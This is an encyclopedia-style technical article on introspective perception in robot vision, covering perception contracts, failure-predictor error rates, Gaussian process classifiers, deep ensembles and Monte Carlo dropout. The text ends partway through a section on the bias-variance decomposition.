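# Introspective perception and learned failure predictors for robot vision

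## What a perception failure is and what a failure predictor does

Introspective perception is the ability of a robot's perception system to estimate, while the robot is running, how reliable its own output is. Many robots and driverless vehicles steer by camera. A neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the position of a lane or the outline of a runway from each image, and the machine acts on the result. These networks make mistakes, often with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the reasons why testing before deployment is often not enough to make these systems safe.

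A failure predictor is any model or score that estimates at run time, without access to the true answer, whether the network is failing. Some papers call it a monitor. Introspection entered robot vision through work on classifiers, particularly Gaussian process classifiers, and its definition has since become stricter. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), early definitions required a system to predict errors in its output given the robot's current state, while later ones required a probability of error tied to the image region the output depends on.

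### The control loop

A camera delivers an image. The primary network, meaning the perception model whose output the robot acts on, turns the image into an estimate. The controller turns the estimate into steering, throttle or braking, the robot moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole cycle as one equation:

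$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\ g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state of the robot at time $t$, such as its speed and its distance to the car ahead, and $e$ is the environment, such as the light and the weather. The function $h$ represents the camera and the network together, $g$ is the controller, and $f$ is the physics that determines the robot's next state. Because $h$ depends on $e$, the same position on a road can give a good estimate in sunshine and a bad one in fog. Because the estimate affects the next state, an error in one frame changes what the camera records afterwards.

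A failure predictor runs alongside this loop, and its alarm triggers a fallback, a safe action such as stopping, slowing down or handing over control. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example on a small drone flying through dense forest. The drone computed a depth map from a single forward camera, and a planner used the map to score 78 candidate paths, each five metres long. A separate trained predictor produced a score between 0 and 1 from the same video. When that score exceeded 0.5, the drone suspended normal planning and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without rotating. Rotation and bad exposure were known to degrade its depth estimates, so this fallback also gave the camera a chance to capture better images.

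### When an error counts as a failure

Every depth estimate has some error. A perception failure is an output whose error exceeds what the task tolerates, and that tolerance depends on the situation. Suppose a robot needs 80 cm to stop and brakes when its depth estimate falls to 1 m, but its network overestimates every distance by 30 cm. When an obstacle is 20 m away, the error makes no difference, because the robot would keep driving with the correct distance too. When the obstacle is 1 m away, the estimate is 1.3 m, so the robot keeps driving instead of braking. It starts braking at a true distance of 70 cm, 10 cm less than it needs to stop. If the network had underestimated the distance by 30 cm instead, the robot would only have stopped early.

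Researchers have found the same dependence in driving. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Dreossi and colleagues on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances to other vehicles. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) quantifies this dependence with a risk function, which gives the expected severity of the consequences of each possible perception error in each state.

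Most studies use a simpler criterion. For object detectors, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, distinguish a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class and a wrong size. Whether a size or position is wrong depends on a threshold. A common measure is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Most applications accept a box at 0.5, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, required 0.7 for detecting runways from a landing aircraft, so boxes scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 count as failures there. Daftry and colleagues used a measure closer to the task, scoring each image by the fraction of candidate flight paths that the drone's perception correctly sorted into safe and colliding.

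Perception failure is narrower than the failure of a whole robot task. An arm that drops a cup its cameras located correctly has failed at the task without a perception failure. Many 2026 monitors for generalist robot policies predict task failure, including those in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026).

### The perception contract

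Designers can try to specify the tolerable error in advance with a perception contract, a bound on perception error under which they have shown the controller to be safe. The bound may depend on the true state. In the braking example, a contract could allow several metres of error at 20 m but an overestimate of at most 20 cm at 1 m.

The formal version in Miao and colleagues starts from a set $R$ of safe states, for instance all positions inside the lane, within which the controller can keep the vehicle if perception is perfect. The contract $M$ assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted estimates, and it must meet two conditions:

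- Conformance: for every state $x$ in $R$ and every environment $e$ in the covered range, the network's estimate $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: for every state $x$ in $R$, any estimate in $M(x)$ leads the controller to an action after which the vehicle is still in $R$.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in $R$ never leaves it, since each step ends where the next may begin. Correctness concerns the controller and the physics, which engineers can analyse with established tools. Conformance is harder to establish, because nobody can write down how a large network responds to all combinations of light and weather. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) therefore estimates it from samples, as the share of cases in which the network's output lies in the permitted set. With 10,000 independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true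 share, at 95% confidence. This share is an average over the conditions sampled, so the network's output may still fall outside the permitted set for the image the robot is currently processing.

The robot also cannot check the contract as it drives, because looking up $M(x)$ requires the true state $x$. If it had the true distance to the obstacle, it would not need the network. Cheng and colleagues point out that most runtime checking of software does not have this problem, because the measured state provides the ground truth. The robot must instead rely on indirect evidence from a second sensor, physical plausibility, consistency between frames, or the network's internal workings.

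*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses such evidence to invert the contract, learning from data a function that produces a set containing the true value with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad despite perception errors, while a baseline controller without them failed. Most failure predictors output something coarser, a score or an alarm, and any safety argument that relies on them has to bound how often the contract is violated without an alarm.

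### What predictors read

The evidence a predictor uses largely determines whether it can warn of a failure before the primary network runs or only afterwards.

A predictor that reads the raw image can run before the network or in parallel with it. *IVOA* (2019), on obstacle avoidance, favours a second model of this kind because it needs no knowledge of the vision system's internals. Daftry and colleagues add that it may be feasible to recognise an image as difficult even when computing the right answer is not. However, difficulty depends partly on the network. Two networks trained on the same images can fail on different images, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that a check wholly independent of the network will struggle to anticipate its particular failures. One way to address this is to train the predictor on the network's own recorded errors.

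Internal activations, the numbers in the network's hidden layers, are available only after the network has at least partly processed the image. Reading them can help because an image can look valid and the output can be numerically confident even when the features that the output normally relies on are missing inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes this gap and notes that the European aviation regulator, in its guidance, names the internal representation as a target for monitoring, along with input and output. But researchers have not agreed on which layer to read, and results vary across datasets.

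The network's outputs are the easiest evidence for a failure predictor to obtain. The predictor can use the network's confidence score, disagreement among several outputs for the same image, or an object that vanishes between frames. Raw confidence is unreliable, however. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then applied them to 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the networks assigned a digit a probability above 0.95.

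A robot's location can help predict a failure before the camera takes an image. If the network did badly at a junction on earlier drives, a robot approaching it has reason for caution. Ferreira and colleagues cite Gurău and colleagues, who used observations gathered over time to predict perception performance, so that a robot could hand control to a human operator where poor performance was predicted.

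### Misses, false alarms and late alarms

An undetected failure is a perception failure that the predictor does not flag. The miss rate is the share of perception failures that go undetected, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the predictor flags as failures. Because the two rates have different denominators, even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false when failures are rare.

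The runway experiment of Dario and colleagues gives an idea of the sizes involved. On 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from training, the primary network was wrong on 20.2% of images. The team tried three simple predictors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach for which the system was designed. Another compared four statistics of the image, such as brightness, with their range in the training data, and another did the same for activations just before the network's output. Converted from shares of all images, the results were:

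| Evidence | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 77% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 80% | 19% |
| Activations | 80% | 8% |
| All three combined | 52% | 39% |

Combining the predictors helped because they caught largely different errors, but their false alarms also added up. Even together, they missed half the failures and rejected well over a third of the good outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system that rejects so many good outputs is not ready for safety-critical use.

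These rates do not account for how late an alarm comes. A car at 20 m/s whose network processes ten frames a second travels two metres between frames, so an alarm that comes ten frames late leaves it 20 m less to brake. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating an alleged case. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" to recognise when conditions such as glare impair them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the impairing conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In a follow-up letter of July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA still calls the defect alleged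 and asks Tesla how long the system took to detect an obscured view after it first appeared, and how long it then took to alert the driver.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many predictors estimate how uncertain the primary network's output is, and researchers classify that uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, and more training data would not remove it. For example, if fog hides a pedestrian, the image lacks the information needed to detect them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, which more training data could reduce. A detector trained only on upright trucks has epistemic uncertainty about an overturned one, even in clear daylight.

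The two kinds of uncertainty require different remedies. A robot in fog benefits from slowing down or using another sensor, while the truck requires new training images. Either kind makes an error more likely but doesn't establish that one has occurred. Ferreira and colleagues hold that, in theory, a monitor would need only a clear understanding of the model's uncertainty. However, methods that estimate uncertainty with provable accuracy are too slow for a moving robot, and the approximations are either still too slow or not dependable enough for safety-critical use.

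### Failure and unusual input

Much research addresses a related problem, out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. This can help predict failures because networks do worse on such inputs on average, but a network can still fail on an input that resembles its training data or succeed on one that doesn't.

A robot's perception can be wrong about a familiar scene and right about an unfamiliar one. A depth network may output the distance to the wall behind a glass door, even if the robot passes that door every day. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that an image classifier misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had been trained on. When they doubled the brightness of test pictures, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so an alarm on every brightened picture would have been false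 about four times out of five.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual input, using the known origin of each picture, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. They tested 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs. When the unusual images showed classes absent from training, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test. It did worse with blurred, over-bright or deliberately manipulated images. A robot on a routine route would probably have a larger share of its errors missed. Every picture of an unknown class is an error by definition and the detector catches all of them, so it misses only errors on ordinary pictures, which make up most of what such a robot sees.

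The runway data of Dario and colleagues show that a detector that checks image statistics can reject many images the network gets right, and also why engineers keep such detectors. Under the mildest camera noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, and the check rejected practically all of them. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The check caught every error, while the predictor that reads the network's activations caught about one in seventeen, even though it had the fewest false alarms on clean images.

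## Introspective classifiers before deep learning

Robotics researchers first used the word introspection for a robot's monitoring of its own operation, and applied it to perception only later. *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (Morris, 2007) is about robots that map mines, tunnels and caves. Failing hardware, unexpected disturbances and software built on wrong assumptions can make it hard for such a robot to determine its own state. Morris's framework tracked the robot's operating mode and planned in the space of possible modes, much as a navigation system tracks and plans positions. It left out perception, which Morris considered a well-understood problem.

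Researchers at Oxford found a related problem in perception, where common classifiers were often confident about things they had never been trained on. Paul, Triebel and colleagues, in *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* (2012), pointed out that most classifiers force an object of an unknown class into one of the known classes. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which averages over many possible decision boundaries and could report high uncertainty about such objects. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, in *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), named this property introspective capacity and defined it as the ability to moderate overconfident classifications according to how well the system's training data qualify it to judge the current input.

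### Uncertain when wrong

An introspective classifier is uncertain when it is wrong and confident when it is right. To measure uncertainty, Grimmett and colleagues used normalised entropy. If a classifier assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_c$ to $c$ classes, this is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{c} p_i \log_c p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it is 0.47 when one class has a probability of 90%, and 0.08 when one has 99%.

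This property differs from accuracy. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues simulated two idealised classifiers in a correction to their longer journal paper, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016). Both classifiers were wrong 25% of the time, but one was equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, while the other made mistakes only when its uncertainty was high. A robot that asks for help whenever its classifier is uncertain would avoid the second classifier's errors but still make many of the first's.

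The difference matters most when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Suppose a classifier gives a probability $p$ that a pedestrian is in the way, and hitting the pedestrian is $C$ times as bad as stopping for nothing. The robot minimises its expected loss by driving on only if $p < 1/(1+C)$, which is about 0.001 when $C = 1{,}000$. If the classifier misses a pedestrian but outputs 0.3, the robot still stops. If it outputs 0.0001, the robot drives on, and the designer would have to raise $C$ about tenfold to change that.

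### One boundary or many

A support vector machine (SVM), one of the most common classifiers in robotics at the time, finds the boundary that separates two classes of training examples with the widest margin. For a new input $x_*$ it computes a score $f(x_*)$, the signed distance from that boundary. To turn the score into a probability, engineers usually fit an S-shaped curve to held-out examples, a procedure known as Platt's method:

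$$p(y_*=1 \mid x_*) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(A f(x_*)+B)}$$

The fitted numbers $A$ and $B$ correct the scale of the scores, but the probability still depends on a single boundary. Other boundaries may separate the training examples almost as well but classify $x_*$ differently, and the formula does not account for them.

A Gaussian process classifier keeps a probability distribution over a whole family of scoring functions. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, and gives more weight to functions that fit the training labels. At a new input, the plausible functions give a range of scores, which the classifier approximates by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_*$ and variance $\sigma_*^2$. It converts each score to a probability and averages the results. With a probit link, which uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ for the conversion, the average has an exact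 solution:

$$p(y_*=1 \mid x_*) = \int \Phi(f_*)\, \mathcal{N}(f_* \mid \mu_*, \sigma_*^2)\, df_* = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_*}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_*^2}}\right)$$

If the mean score is 2 and the variance is 0, all plausible functions give the same score, and the probability is $\Phi(2) = 0.977$. If the variance is 9 instead, about a quarter of the plausible functions have a negative score and so predict the other class. The probability falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{10}) = 0.74$, and the normalised entropy rises from 0.16 to 0.83. The predicted class stays the same, because variance can move the probability towards 0.5 but not past it.

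The variance depends on how close the new input is to the training data. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, give it as

$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + W^{-1})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_*$$

The first term is the variance before training. The second is the reduction due to the training examples. Here $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the similarity of the new input to each training example, $K$ holds the examples' similarities to one another, and $W$ reflects how much the labels constrain the scores. The squared exponential, a common non-linear kernel, falls towards zero with distance. With this kernel, the reduction and the mean score both approach zero far from all training examples, so the probability approaches 0.5. The score of an SVM with the same kernel instead approaches a constant, which the fitted curve maps to a fixed probability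 that may be far from 0.5.

The normal distribution in these formulas is an approximation. Kuss and Rasmussen compared two ways of finding it in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (2005) and preferred expectation propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the approximation to match the mean and variance of the true distribution. Grimmett and colleagues used this method for their standard Gaussian process classifiers.

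### The Oxford experiments

In both papers, Grimmett and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between two German road signs, "stop" and "lorries prohibited". They then tested the classifiers on five kinds of sign absent from training, such as "yield" and "keep left". Every answer about these signs was necessarily wrong, so an introspective classifier should have been uncertain about all of them.

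The 2016 paper compared seven classifiers. Besides Gaussian processes and SVMs, it included LogitBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one boundary, and a random forest, which reports the share of 500 separately trained trees that vote for each class. It also included the informative vector machine, a faster Gaussian process classifier that keeps only the most informative training examples. All seven separated the two known signs perfectly. Their normalised entropy on the unseen signs, averaged over 40 rounds of training, was very different:

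| Classifier | Average over five signs | Lowest sign | Highest sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, linear kernel | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian process, non-linear kernel | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| SVM, non-linear kernel | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

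An entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a probability of about 80% for one of the two signs, 0.51 to 89%, and 0.02 to 99.8%. The Gaussian process classifiers were therefore less overconfident than the others, but 80% is still high for an answer that cannot be right.

The values depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2013 paper, which used the same seven signs, the non-linear Gaussian process averaged 0.56 and the non-linear SVM 0.30. Both figures rose by 0.16 to 0.21 between the papers, nearly as much as the gap between the two methods. In 2013, the linear Gaussian process was less uncertain than the non-linear SVM on three of the five unseen signs, so averaging over boundaries did not guarantee an advantage.

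Grimmett and colleagues also tested detection, in which a classifier separates one kind of object from everything else. They used traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The SVMs and LogitBoost were generally more confident than the Gaussian processes, whether they were right or wrong. A robot that accepted only confident outputs would therefore make fewer mistakes with a Gaussian process, but would reject more correct answers. The random forest was uncertain about almost everything. Grimmett and colleagues say it may be introspective, but is less useful than a classifier that can also be confident when it is right.

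### The correction

The last experiment in the 2016 paper simulated the choice between stopping and driving on, and penalized a missed object up to ten million times as heavily as a needless stop. The SVMs incurred large penalties, and the paper concluded that classifiers that average over possible boundaries make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

The correction withdraws this conclusion. The procedure that fitted the SVMs' probabilities had never returned a value between roughly one in a million and 0.0025, and had moved some outputs from that range to below one in a million. Suppose the output for a pedestrian should have been 0.002, and a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The robot should stop, because 0.002 is above the threshold of 0.001, but it drives on if the defect has moved the output below one in a million.

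After Grimmett and colleagues fixed the procedure, the SVMs made better decisions, although the linear SVM still made some catastrophic ones. In additional runs, the linear Gaussian process also made catastrophic decisions on the KITTI cars. The random forest avoided serious errors only by being uncertain about every decision. The results on unseen signs did not change, but Grimmett and colleagues now describe the Gaussian processes as only slightly more introspective than the SVMs, and find no consistent benefit for high-confidence decisions.

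### Choosing what to ask

Better uncertainty estimates can also help a robot learn. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013) mapped the traffic lights along a street in Paris, using a classifier that could request human labels for the images it was least certain about. They trained an informative vector machine and an SVM on the same 400 images, then used each to select up to 50 more from a new batch of 1,000. They trained new classifiers of both types on each enlarged set. Over 100 repetitions, both types did better with the images selected by the informative vector machine, which suggests that its uncertainty was better at identifying what a classifier still needed to learn.

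The defect that led to the 2016 correction would not explain this result, because it affected only very small probabilities. Only images with an entropy above 0.97 were eligible, which means their probabilities were between about 0.4 and 0.6.

In a longer test, both classifiers started with 550 images and could query 50 labels per round. The informative vector machine began with the lower detection score but had overtaken the SVM by the second round. It also trained in about 1.5 seconds, while the SVM took about ten minutes. However, the SVM's time included a search over 144 combinations of settings, each checked ten times, so the comparison gives little information about how long a single fit takes.

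Triebel and colleagues also checked that the sparse classifier was still introspective. On 11,000 test images, a version that kept 20% of its training examples produced about 6,000 correct outputs and fewer than ten wrong ones with an entropy below 0.5. Accepting only these outputs means withholding the other 45% or so, most of which were correct. A mapping system can refer the withheld outputs to a person later, but a moving robot would need a fallback for each one.

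Berczi, Posner and Barfoot (2015), in *Learning to assess terrain from human demonstration using an introspective Gaussian-process classifier*, applied introspective classification to deciding whether a robot can drive over the terrain it meets. An operator drove the robot for a short time to collect examples of passable and impassable ground, and the classifier then assessed new terrain. According to Grimmett and colleagues, this work confirmed the advantage of Gaussian processes over SVMs.

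### Cost, features and kernels

Standard Gaussian processes need much more memory and computation as the training set grows. With $N$ examples, the matrix $K$ has $N^2$ entries, and the computation needed to solve the equations grows with $N^3$, so ten times as many images require about a thousand times as much computation. According to *Trust Your Robots!* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2021), the limit is generally around 10,000 examples. Grimmett and colleagues trained on only 750 of the more than 84,000 examples in their pedestrian dataset, partly because a larger training set would have made the rare errors they wanted to study even rarer.

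A more basic objection is that the classifiers measured distance from the training data using features extracted from the images rather than the images themselves. For road signs, Grimmett and colleagues reduced each image to a list of 200 numbers recording how well it matched 200 small image patches, and the kernel compared these lists. The classifier therefore treats two different signs as similar if they match the patches in similar ways. Speed-limit signs for 70 km/h produced the most confident wrong answers, probably because they resemble the "lorries prohibited" sign.

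The variance also depends on the kernel's length scale, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With the squared exponential kernel, two inputs three units apart have a similarity of 0.01 if the length scale is 1, but 0.61 if it is 3. The same unfamiliar object can therefore get a high or low variance. Engineers normally choose the length scale that best explains the training labels, which contain no information about classes the robot has yet to meet. Grimmett and colleagues concede that a new class is not guaranteed to lie far from the training data, and that one can only hope the kernel separates it.

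### Carrying the idea to neural networks

Deep networks made both problems more pressing because they train on far more images and learn their own features. Some researchers turned to separate models that predict errors from the image, believing these can do so better than a classifier's own confidence. Triebel, by then at the German Aerospace Center, worked with colleagues there on averaging over many plausible networks instead. For instance, in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner and colleagues (2022) used a network with a distribution over its weights to classify objects in two robot applications.

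Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, applied a Laplace approximation to an ordinary trained network. This approximation uses a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wider in directions where changing the weights does less to worsen the fit to the training data. They drew 30 sets of weights from it, ran the network with each, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

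This approximation can include many poor networks, because the true distribution of good weights is rarely bell-shaped. Accuracy falls if the normal distribution is too wide, and all 30 networks are nearly identical if it is too narrow, so Humt and colleagues used an automatic search to choose its width. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.57 to 0.18 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly, from 93.3% to 93.6%. A random search reduced the gap to 0.41 points, so most of the improvement came from the Laplace approximation rather than the search method. But the test used photographs of familiar classes, so it does not show how the network would respond to an unknown object. Running a network 30 times per image is also a heavy load for a robot's computer.

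Lee and colleagues avoided the repeated runs by using a Gaussian process to estimate only the uncertainty and leaving the predictions to the trained network. Their kernel is derived from the network and treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. To reduce computation, they divided the training data into clusters of similar examples and gave each cluster its own small Gaussian process. Ten processes with 1,000 examples each need about a hundredth of the computation of a single process with 10,000. Dividing the data can cause abrupt jumps in uncertainty at the borders between clusters, so the team added a constraint that makes neighbouring processes match there.

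For classification, the network's raw scores $z$ are divided by a factor that grows with the variance $\Sigma$ from the Gaussian process:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\Sigma}}\right)$$

Softmax converts scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. As in the probit formula, higher variance shrinks the scores and makes the probabilities more even. The method handled about two million data points in a task on robot arm movement. On a small drone's onboard computer, it detected objects more than 12 times faster than Monte Carlo dropout, a common method that runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

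A kernel taken from the network removes the need to choose features by hand, but it makes the uncertainty estimate depend on what the network has learned. If the network responds similarly to an overturned truck and an empty road, the kernel will treat the two as similar, and the variance may stay low even when the prediction is wrong.

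## Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks as signs of error

An ordinary neural network produces one output per image and doesn't indicate whether an equally good network would have produced a different one. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout generate several outputs for the same image and measure how much they differ. Evidential networks avoid this repetition by learning to output an uncertainty score along with the estimate. A robot can use any of these scores to predict failure, switching to a fallback when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

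### Deep ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out a simple procedure for neural networks:

1. Choose a network design with two outputs, an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that represents noise in the data. A loss based on the Gaussian likelihood trains both.
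2. Make $M$ copies with different random starting weights. Five is the recommended number.
3. Train every copy on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. At run time, pass each image through all the copies and combine their outputs.

Because the copies start from different weights, they end up with different weights that fit the training data about equally well. Their outputs should be similar on images like those in the training set and can diverge on other images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each copy a random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and this approach made the results worse.

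The combined estimate $\mu_*$ is the average of the individual estimates. The combined variance has two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

The mean of the networks' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to an obstacle as 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The mean variance is 0.09 m² and the variance of the means is 0.5 m². The total variance is 0.59 m², a standard deviation of 0.77 m, and most of that variance comes from disagreement between the networks.

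Engineers often leave out the variance output and use only the spread of the estimates. On a small synthetic problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variance. Engineers still do it because it works with networks that have no variance output. For example, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines several separately trained models that detect stop signs and uses the standard deviation of their probabilities as a "heuristic surrogate" for the models' unknown uncertainties.

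### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend on any one unit. Engineers normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on to estimate uncertainty. In this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, a single network processes the same image many times with different units switched off, and the variation among its outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

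Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied this method to depth estimation and to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They used a dropout rate of 20% after each convolutional layer and ran the network 50 times per image. If run $t$ of $T$ produces an estimate $\hat{y}_t$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$, the total variance is

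$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{\sigma}_t^2 + \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{y}_t\right)^2\right]$$

This is the same split as for an ensemble, with the variance of the means in square brackets.

The theoretical justification for Monte Carlo dropout comes from Bayesian statistics. An ideal prediction would average the outputs from all possible sets of network weights, counting each set in proportion to its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that average for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training can be understood as fitting a simpler distribution to the ideal distribution over weights, so that each run with random units turned off uses weights sampled from the simpler distribution.

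Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question this interpretation. The ideal distribution depends on the training data, but engineers often set the dropout rate without using that data. A higher rate can increase the spread of the outputs even though the evidence about the scene is unchanged. They find it more plausible that dropout acts as an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Writing about robotics, Humt and colleagues add that the method often underestimates uncertainty and requires dropout layers, which most modern networks lack.

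Newer variants switch off larger parts of the network. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring values carry similar information, so removing single values has little effect. DropBlock therefore removes contiguous regions. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, skip whole blocks of layers instead. Many current detectors consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $F_l$ to their input $x_l$. The method multiplies the correction by a random number $b_l$ that is either 0 or 1:

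$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l F_l(x_l)$$

When $b_l$ is 0, the input passes through unchanged. In tests with the object detectors YOLO and RT-DETR, this method was slightly better than Monte Carlo dropout at calibration and at ranking outputs by reliability.

### Disagreement about classes

For a classifier, each network or dropout run gives a list of class probabilities $p_t$. The entropy of their average $\bar{p}$ measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the runs disagree:

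$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Suppose every run of a classifier gives a 50% probability that a dark shape in fog is a pedestrian. The normalised entropy of the average is 1, its maximum, but the mutual information is 0 because the image is equally ambiguous in every run. If half the runs instead give 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still 1, but each run has an entropy of only 0.08, so the mutual information is 0.92.

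Mutual information is therefore suitable for choosing images to label and add to the training set. It can be too narrow for a failure alarm, because the classifier is as likely to be wrong about the ambiguous shape as about the one on which the runs disagree. Total entropy is high for both shapes.

### Cost per frame

The main practical obstacle is computation, because run time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks or samples. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes this as a drawback for large perception models. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, and running it 50 times took about 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. The slowdown is much smaller if only the last few layers use dropout, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

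Faster processors have reduced these times but not the ratio between them. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) timed a street-scene segmentation network on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A single run took 59 milliseconds, and Monte Carlo dropout with ten samples took 656. A car at 20 m/s travels 1.2 m during the single run and 13 m during Monte Carlo dropout.

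The same study reduced the computation an ensemble needs by training ten copies of the network's decoder on top of one shared encoder. The encoder turns the image into features, and the decoder turns the features into an output. This sub-ensemble took 315 milliseconds, about half as long as dropout. Sharing an encoder limits how far the decoders can disagree, because they all receive the same features. If the encoder misses a thin cable, none of the decoders can recover it.

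### When the estimates agree on the wrong answer

Using disagreement as a failure predictor assumes that estimates spread out when they are wrong. Suppose a robot is 6 m from a glass door, and five depth networks output 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m, roughly the distance to the wall behind the door. The standard deviation is only 0.14 m, but the average is 4 m too high. A robot that triggers its fallback when the spread exceeds half a metre would keep driving towards the glass.

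The average squared error of $M$ estimates $\hat{y}_m$ with mean $\bar{y}$ and true value $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat{y}_m-y)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{y}-y)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat{y}_m-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

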